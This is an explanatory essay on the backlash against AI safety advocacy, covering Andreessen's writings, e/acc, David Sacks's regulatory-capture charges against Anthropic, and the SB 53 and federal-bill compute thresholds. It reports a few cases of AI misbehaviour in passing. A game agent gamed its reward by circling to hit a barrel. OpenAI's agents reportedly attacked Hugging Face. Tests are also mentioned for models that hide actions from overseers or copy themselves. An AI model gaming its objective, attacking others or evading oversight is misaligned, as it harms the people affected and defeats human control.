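# The backlash against AI safety advocacy and its effect on safety-minded staff at AI companies

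## The dispute and the people in it

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced AI could do severe harm, including human extinction, and that the companies building it need tighter limits. Since 2023 it has met a backlash. Investors, technologists who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and officials of the second Trump administration have called the warnings irrational or self-serving. Some also say the alarm hinders more serious work on safety.

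Campaigners are the obvious targets when an investor or a White House adviser attacks AI safety advocacy, but some of the people who build AI share part of the campaigners' worry and hear the attacks too. These employees might become more afraid to speak, lose influence inside their companies, or lose allies outside. They might also carry on much as before.

### Three groups that overlap

Outside advocates are campaigners, nonprofits and writers who press for AI safety but do not work at AI companies. Insiders are current employees of leading AI companies who take severe AI risk seriously, whether or not safety is their job. The critics of both groups are accelerationists, investors, some company executives and some officials.

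The closest thing to a public count of insiders is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The count is only a rough guide, because people could sign without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and ordinary technical staff. All of them fit the definition of an insider, though a chief executive risks very different things by signing than a new hire does.

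People and money move between the groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research and now coaches video creators on how to talk about AI catastrophe. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants, and some of the people they supported went to work at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a critic of its safety practices, told the newspaper that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies."

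Anthropic is the hardest company to place in this dispute. It builds and sells the Claude models, so it is one of the companies that advocates want governments to restrain, but it also employs many safety-minded staff, including several of its founders. It is also the critics' favorite target. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and two of the safety movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend without limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with President Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Because attacking the advocates can also hurt a competitor, the attackers' motives are hard to judge.

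OpenAI and Meta have also taken both sides of the dispute. OpenAI officially endorsed the employees' letter, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had earlier blamed "doomer" rhetoric for a firebomb attack on the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

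### Accelerationists and "doomers"

In this dispute, an accelerationist believes that AI should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. In philosophy, Nick Land and others had earlier used "accelerationism" for the idea of intensifying capitalism until it transforms society. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the version relevant here in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development."

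Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is the online movement that turned this view into a slogan and an identity. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and from which many people in AI safety have come. E/acc's well-known supporters included Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

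Verdon set out the argument behind the jokes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote under the pseudonym beff. He argued that a society is too complex for any central authority to model well, and that it adapts because people try many different things and the useful ones spread. Regulation reduces the variety of things people try, so it slows adaptation, and over a long enough period a tightly controlled society falls behind a freer one. When a new technology appears, Verdon concluded, letting the market find uses for it works "much better than fear-mongering." This general case against central control does not show whether a particular AI system is dangerous, and it works best for mistakes that a society can survive and learn from. People who fear extinction say that society could not survive the mistake they have in mind.

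Hostility to AI safety was part of e/acc from the start. In a recorded conversation from March 2023 (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023), Beff recalled that the founders began by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that." Yet The New Atlantis quotes another founder, Bayeslord, who insisted that e/acc supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" and said that the people he wanted to see lose were "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry." On that account, engineers who make models more dependable are colleagues, but the many insiders who also tell the public that the models might kill everyone are opponents.

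Not all critics of safety advocacy are accelerationists. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, attacked the idea of licenses for AI work without joining any movement. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI "czar," told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to go ahead and slow down, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He objected to their asking for something in return, and he preferred product liability to government approvals.

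Critics call people who think that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity "doomers." The word was already internet slang for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring civilization down. Many of the people it now describes dislike it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety, notes that they would more likely call themselves advocates for AI safety than literal doomsayers. Most of these people say that catastrophe is possible and that better policy could prevent it, whereas a doomsayer announces that the end is coming. The label also hides large disagreements over how likely disaster is and how soon it might come. An insider who puts the risk at a few percent and a campaigner who expects extinction by default can both be called doomers.

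### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Suppose a legislature required every company that trains a large language model to buy an outside safety audit costing $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that on the audit. A start-up with $3 million in revenue could not pay for it, and would have to close or sell itself to the bigger company.

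The audit might still make models safer. The gap in cost would not prove capture either, because capture also requires that the big company shaped the rule to its own advantage. If the legislature exempted small developers, most of that advantage would disappear. Anyone weighing a charge of capture therefore has to look at a proposal's costs and thresholds as well as its supporters.

TheWrap's 2023 column *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that large firms have compliance departments, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), written from the left, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

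### Chronology

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI."
- **6 June 2023:** Andreessen replied with *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which called the public fear a moral panic.
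- **16 October 2023:** Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he described preventable deaths caused by slowing AI as "a form of murder."
- **14 October 2025:** Sacks, then still in the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.
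- **28 July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace AI development, meaning to limit its speed deliberately without a general halt.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives," a charge that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* credits with setting off alarm in both parties in Congress.
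- **September 2026:** Amodei called for the industry to slow down.
- **Mid-September 2026:** Sacks described the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated," according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.
- **November 2026:** Amodei proposed legislation for the leading labs, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).
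- **1 December 2026:** Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

The October 2025 accusation was a response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was quoting Clark, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks, a White House official, treated Clark's public statement of fear as corporate strategy.

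### Three claims that people run together

Critics of safety advocacy make three different claims, often in the same paragraph: that the warnings are false, that the people giving them are insincere or motivated by gain, and that the warnings damage serious safety work.

Whether the warnings are false depends on what AI systems can do and will do. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that events had refuted the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever people can do). One product release was weak evidence for such broad claims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence." Less than a year later, *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the leading companies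 believed they could be close to automating AI research, which greatly weakens the argument from slow progress. This doesn't prove that AI will escape control, but it does mean that Sacks and Krishnan drew their conclusions too early.

Andreessen questioned the sincerity of professional AI safety experts, writing that they "are paid to be doomers." A salary is a fair reason to scrutinize what someone says, but it doesn't show whether they believe it, let alone whether it is true. Cardiologists earn their living from heart disease, and their warnings about it can still be sincere and correct. The accusation also fits some people better than others. A chief executive whose company might gain from a new rule has a motive that a junior researcher who resigns over the risk does not obviously share.

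The damage claim is about consequences, and it can be true even if the other two are false. Andreessen allowed that a moral panic may start from "a legitimate concern," but argued that the hysteria then makes serious problems harder to confront. He also borrowed an economist's account of reform movements, in which sincere believers, the "Baptists," give cover to "bootleggers" who profit from the rules. He wrote that this happens "even when the Baptists are right." Tan made a milder version of the point when he told TheWrap that doomers could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms."

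Even if the risk is real and everyone who warns of it is honest, lawmakers might respond with a bad rule that protects the largest companies. Or they might tire of hearing about extinction and stop listening to the engineer who wants a modest testing requirement. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, described something close to this second outcome to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, to the detriment of work on civil rights. But Hickok blamed the money going to both camps, which complicates the critics' case, because if a polarized debate harms safety work, those who attack the advocates are helping to polarize it. Even a sincere and accurate attack on campaigners can make it harder for an insider to raise a concern at work.

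## The case that alarm discredits AI safety

Andreessen wrote the fullest version of the claim that alarm does damage in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He told a podcast host that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Before discussing the people who were afraid, he listed what he thought people stood to lose: an endlessly patient tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, and faster economic growth.

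### Panic and the people who profit from it

Andreessen argued that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off fears that it would ruin society. He conceded that some of those technologies did real harm, but said that hysteria gets in the way of "actually serious concerns" while activists and executives use the fear to demand new laws.

Late in the essay, he turned to the risks he took seriously. He had rejected four common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. But he accepted a fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI to defend against hackers, biological attacks and fake videos, the last through cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is real. He wrote that the world would be much safer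 if the effort "fixated on the futile prospect of banning AI" went into this work. He named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk.

So part of the damage Andreessen had in mind was wasted talent. If a government has ten AI experts and all ten spend the year drafting rules to prevent an AI takeover, none of them is protecting the power grid from AI-assisted hackers. But he gave no evidence that this had happened, and the two kinds of work overlap. For example, testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon is useful whether the worry is terrorists using the model or the model acting on its own.

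Andreessen's historical argument is also weaker than it looks. He relied on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people were in the archive. Because the archive collects false alarms, it would make any warning look false.

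Andreessen then asked who gains from the panic, and compared those calling for AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists were devout Christians who supported the law because they believed drink was destroying society, while the bootleggers made fortunes selling liquor illegally. He didn't doubt that AI's Baptists were sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and he cast chief executives as the bootleggers. He argued that the bootleggers usually get the law they want because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

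Andreessen's modern example was banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail," meaning so large that the government would have to rescue them. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but he said the big banks co-opted it and became "much, much larger."

Dodd-Frank is a better analogy for AI regulation than Prohibition is. Bootleggers got rich by breaking the law, while a large AI company would get rich by complying with a law that its rivals couldn't afford to follow. But a bank that grew after 2010 did not necessarily grow because of Dodd-Frank. JPMorgan Chase had already acquired two failing rivals, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, in 2008. Andreessen didn't identify any provisions that the big banks had shaped or that small banks couldn't bear, as he needed to do to show regulatory capture. His warning about badly drafted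 laws doesn't depend on the example, however.

Andreessen also applied the word "bootlegger" too broadly, to people whose universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to "foster AI panic." His line about experts "paid to be doomers" rests on the same idea. But a university researcher gains nothing from a law that keeps out competitors. She gets only a salary, which she could probably earn by studying something else. One of Andreessen's links for the accusation leads to a Stanford report, but Jacobs pointed out that its researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as dangers.

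A fairer version of the complaint is that funders who worry about catastrophe tend to hire people who share that worry, so agreement among those people is weaker evidence than it seems. The same reasoning applies to the optimism of investors who profit when AI companies succeed.

### Falsifiability and the cult comparison

Andreessen said he would judge the arguments on their merits because attacking motives wasn't enough. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error." He argued that evolution primed animals to fight for survival and that AI has no such history. He described AI as code that people own and control, and said it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will."

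He then asked the believers, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and complained that the usual reply was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

He had a point. A campaigner who treats every harmless new model as a lucky escape is no longer making a scientific claim, and a government can't do much with a warning that no observation could weaken. But nobody can test human extinction and report the result, so the useful tests concern steps that might lead there, such as whether a model hides what it is doing from the people who oversee it or can copy itself to another computer. Researchers can run those tests, and some of the results could be reassuring. The toaster comparison also works only if a machine must be alive to be dangerous, and a chess program can beat a person without wanting anything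 in the human sense.

Andreessen didn't hold himself to the same standard. He wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will," and he named no observation that would change his mind.

Andreessen found the case for extinction so weak that he looked for other reasons why people believed it. He suggested that some of those who build and fund AI were confessing guilt to claim credit for important work. He borrowed the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had said something similar about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Andreessen advised watching what such people do and ignoring what they say.

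He also called AI risk a cult and wrote that it had drawn in industry experts and rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserted AI into it in brackets. In his version, the arrival of AI is the upheaval, and bans and airstrikes are the dramatic events that believers think can change the world. Outsiders are right to be wary of a close-knit group with a theory of the end of the world. But much of the definition would also fit someone who expects AI to bring a golden age, and a group's strange habits don't show that it is wrong about AI.

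An extreme proposal can hurt moderate advocates of AI safety when a hostile critic chooses the most frightening idea campaigners have proposed and attributes it to all of them. Andreessen linked to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. He then described believers in AI risk in general as "already calling for physical violence." Jacobs objected that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic of AI.

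Alignment researchers got similar treatment. Andreessen applied the term "AI alignment" to concerns about hate speech and misinformation, and he urged readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI. Gordon (2023) noted in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen cited no specific case of AI censorship going too far. Many alignment researchers would not recognize themselves in his description, since they are trying to make systems do what people intend. But Andreessen had noticed a real irritation among some people who feared extinction. They disliked sharing a vocabulary with campaigners on other harms so much that they proposed renaming their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism."

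### The manifesto's list of enemies

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* four months later. Fortune (2023) described it as a sequel that took the June essay's themes to new extremes. Andreessen argued that medicine was still in "the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and that AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he likened those deaths to murder.

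Some people would die because of a delay. If AI-assisted medicine would save a million lives a year, for example, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. But the delay might also make a catastrophe less likely. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 8,000 would save a million lives on average, so any larger reduction would make the delay worthwhile. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on his earlier claim that the risk is imaginary, or on a belief that slowing down wouldn't reduce it, perhaps because China would carry on.

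Under the heading "The Enemy," he claimed that society had endured six decades of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He listed a dozen names for the campaign, including "existential risk," "trust and safety," "tech ethics" and "risk management," along with "sustainability" and "de-growth."

Andreessen listed trust and safety and tech ethics as enemy ideas and wrote that "our enemies are not bad people." VentureBeat overstated this when it reported that he had singled out trust and safety and tech ethics teams as enemies. But he also described people who hold the ideas as "captured" and suffering from a resentment that damages them and the people they care about.

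Andreessen's October list of enemies is hard to reconcile with his June essay, in which he complained that hysteria gets in the way of serious work. The list includes "trust and safety" and "risk management", which are ordinary names for that work. Trust and safety teams remove child sexual abuse material and incitement to violence from online services, and in June he had accepted that such content was nearly universally off limits. Risk managers at banks and airlines work out what could go wrong.

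Andreessen could reply that he objects to a political campaign that hides behind respectable names, and that he still favors cyberdefense and biological defense. But he didn't make that distinction in the manifesto. An engineer who followed the June essay's advice by dropping talk of extinction and concentrating on practical tests could still have found her job description on the October list. At least in Andreessen's case, then, alarm can't be the whole reason for hostility to safety work. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a podcast episode in which its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), discussed it.

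### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Andreessen wrote as an investor, but David Sacks was White House AI and crypto czar when he made the bootlegger argument against a single company, Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, he responded to Jack Clark's essay by accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Lee quotes him.

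Whether Anthropic used fear as a strategy depends on its motives, which can't be determined from Clark's essay. The claim that the company caused a wave of state laws has to be checked against evidence of lobbying and votes. Anthropic was certainly paying for influence. Gizmodo, which called regulatory capture in AI "a real concern," cited a Politico figure of $910,000 for the company's lobbying and a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new super PACs with a pro-AI message. We can't tell from those sums who shaped which law, but a critic who thinks such spending discredits Anthropic should be at least as suspicious of its opponents.

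Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 but continued to advise the president. Constantin describes him as chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, while VandeHei and Allen (2026) call him its co-chair in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Sacks called the vision "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026).

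His argument got stronger in September, after the four biggest labs all endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. The conservative site Townhall made his point in a headline, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), and told the companies that they didn't need Washington's permission. Sacks refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "I think this is becoming a panic," using Andreessen's word.

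It is fair to ask executives who think their own products could end in disaster why they would wait for a law before slowing down. A company can delay a model without one, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But a company that stops alone may let a rival take the lead. The labs would rather slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce.

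Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it makes Sacks's advice look awkward, because he told two competitors to agree not to build something and also to stop asking for antitrust protection.

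His alternative to an approval regime was product liability. A company releases its product when it likes and pays if the product hurts someone, so it has a reason to be careful and no official has to decide in advance what is safe. The idea has support far from the American right. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so a victim won't have to prove the maker was careless. Liability could work well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

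Sacks again questioned motives when he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated," as Hallas reported. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it seems unlikely that he was trying to raise the value of his own shares, though he could still have had help with the timing or the publicity.

When Amodei published his plan for legislation on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" and this time explained why. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially labs that sell a single family of models, but would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses. For example, if every model needed an outside audit, a lab with one large model would pay for one audit, while a much smaller engineering firm with 40 small models,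 each adapted to a different task, would pay for 40.

This charge holds if the rules would cover small custom models, but Amodei had proposed them for the leading labs. Exempting small models would answer the objection but make the rules somewhat less protective. Advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain.

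### Whether Washington stopped listening

If alarm discredits AI safety, politicians should take the warnings less seriously as they get louder. The fall of 2026 was a rough test of this, with mixed results. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'," September 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed," November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations," November 2026).

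Between those remarks, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a "monumental political liability." This gives the critics some support, since officials who are tired of AI leaders may stop listening to their warnings. But Trump became more open to guardrails during two months of unusually loud warnings, the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts. He may have had other reasons, and his position changed only modestly.

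### What the critics imply about insiders

If insiders are Andreessen's Baptists, they are dupes. On this view, a researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* because she wanted safer AI unwittingly lobbied for her company. Sacks's remark comes close to describing Coxon as a dupe too, someone whose resignation served other people's plans.

To call insiders bootleggers is to accuse them of supporting regulation for profit. The charge has some force against employees who own shares in a company that new rules might protect. But a slowdown would also delay the products that make those shares valuable, and a junior employee who objects to a launch may be risking her job.

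The claim that alarm discredits AI safety is more charitable to insiders, because it grants that they do serious work and holds that louder allies make that work harder. For example, a manager who has just read campaigners' talk of airstrikes on data centers might dismiss an engineer as a doomer when she asks for two more weeks to test a model. The engineer would then have good reason to keep her distance from the campaigners. But the manager could just as easily have learned to associate safety concerns with doomers from Andreessen, who called AI risk a cult, or from Sacks, who called it a business strategy.

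## The replies from Anthropic and safety advocates

Sacks's attack in October 2025 was a response to a comparison that Jack Clark had made in a talk in Berkeley. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that people who turn on the light today instead find "true creatures." He repeated the comparison on X, and Sacks was replying to that post, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

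Clark gave reasons for his concern as well as imagery that is easy to mock. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting a barrel, so it kept circling back to hit it, set itself on fire and never finished the race. Clark argued that a language model trained to be helpful has the same problem, because the score it learns from only approximates what people want. He also worried that AI had begun to write some of the code for its successors.

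He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about job losses, mental health and misbehaving models. He also wanted his audience to listen to people more and spend less time trying to convince them that particular disasters would happen.

In one passage that does help Sacks's case, Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that his audience should have policies ready for it. That is a political strategy, and it works better when people are frightened. But campaigners on most issues plan for when the public starts paying attention, and none of the disclosures Clark named would shut out smaller companies.

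Amodei (2025) replied a week after the attack with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which listed the company's agreements with the Trump administration, including a $200 million defense contract. 404 Media's headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, fairly summarized the tone. Most of the statement was reassurance, but two of its points bear on regulatory capture.

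Amodei noted that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and that the Senate had rejected it by 99 votes to 1. One company's lobbying can't plausibly explain such a lopsided vote, so Sacks probably exaggerated when he held Anthropic "principally responsible" for the states' interest in regulation. Amodei also said that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is less convincing, because a company could welcome start-ups that build products like tax assistants on Claude and still not want any that train competing models.

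Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys." He acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Neither was discussing what any law would do. Sriram Krishnan came closer when he accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country." A company is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so a big state's rules tend to spread. But his complaint is about which government decides, and it would apply equally to good and bad laws.

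### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the broader suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to sell products, distract from other harms or capture regulators. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he called all of these explanations "clearly false" and gave three arguments against them.

Alexander first argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. Alexander guessed the numbers would be higher now.

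These figures need some care because disempowerment is a broader category than extinction, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. In the group's previous survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. But even 38% is far too many researchers for a corporate plot, and most of them had no product to promote.

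Alexander also pointed to people who gave up money or position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, isn't worried, and Alexander noted that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

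The second argument was that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in tech and more than seven years before Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. The proposal for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 closely resembles that plan.

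Alexander's third argument was that, as corporate plots, these would be "incredibly dumb." Anthropic's experience partly supports him, since its warnings have brought it an enemy in the White House and a lawsuit, but they haven't obviously hurt sales. Amodei put the company's annual revenue rate at $7 billion in October 2025, and it had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A company growing this fast might see a plot as clever even if it would have looked foolish in 2021.

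Alexander makes a good case that the leaders mean what they say, but Andreessen's point about Baptists and bootleggers doesn't depend on their being insincere. A chief executive who has feared AI since 2013 can still support a law that happens to ruin his competitors. Whether a law would do that depends on which companies it covers and what it makes them do.

### Who would bear the cost of the rules

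California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best test because it is law and Anthropic supported it. It covers developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

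SB 53 requires any developer that crosses the computing line, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic report when it releases a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Amodei was therefore not quite right when he wrote on X in August 2026 that the law "completely" exempts companies below the revenue line, though its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to companies above it.

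Few small companies will ever cross SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its maximum speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that can spend that much on one training run can also afford to report on it. On this evidence, SB 53 isn't regulatory capture, since it puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Amodei also says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption.

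Sacks had a better case against a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026. The draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, a tenth of California's threshold. Sacks wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," but he thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. He later pointed out that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

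By the earlier calculation, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford, and the price will keep falling as chips improve. A bill that uses that threshold needs a revenue exemption like California's or a threshold that rises over time, and either would be easy to write. If Anthropic resisted both, the accusation of regulatory capture would become much stronger.

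Safety advocates instead complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Under the draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The complaint matters because a company can capture regulation by keeping it mild as well as by making it expensive. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

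In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each leading lab with access like an employee's, that labs in democratic countries agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

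Amodei has given two answers about whether pacing would protect Anthropic, and they are hard to reconcile. In August, he wrote that pacing would restrain the best models but not the ones catching up, so it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers." In a September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Both can be true if the leading labs keep their positions relative to each other while weaker companies close the gap. But an investor reading the September essay could reasonably conclude that Anthropic expected to stay ahead.

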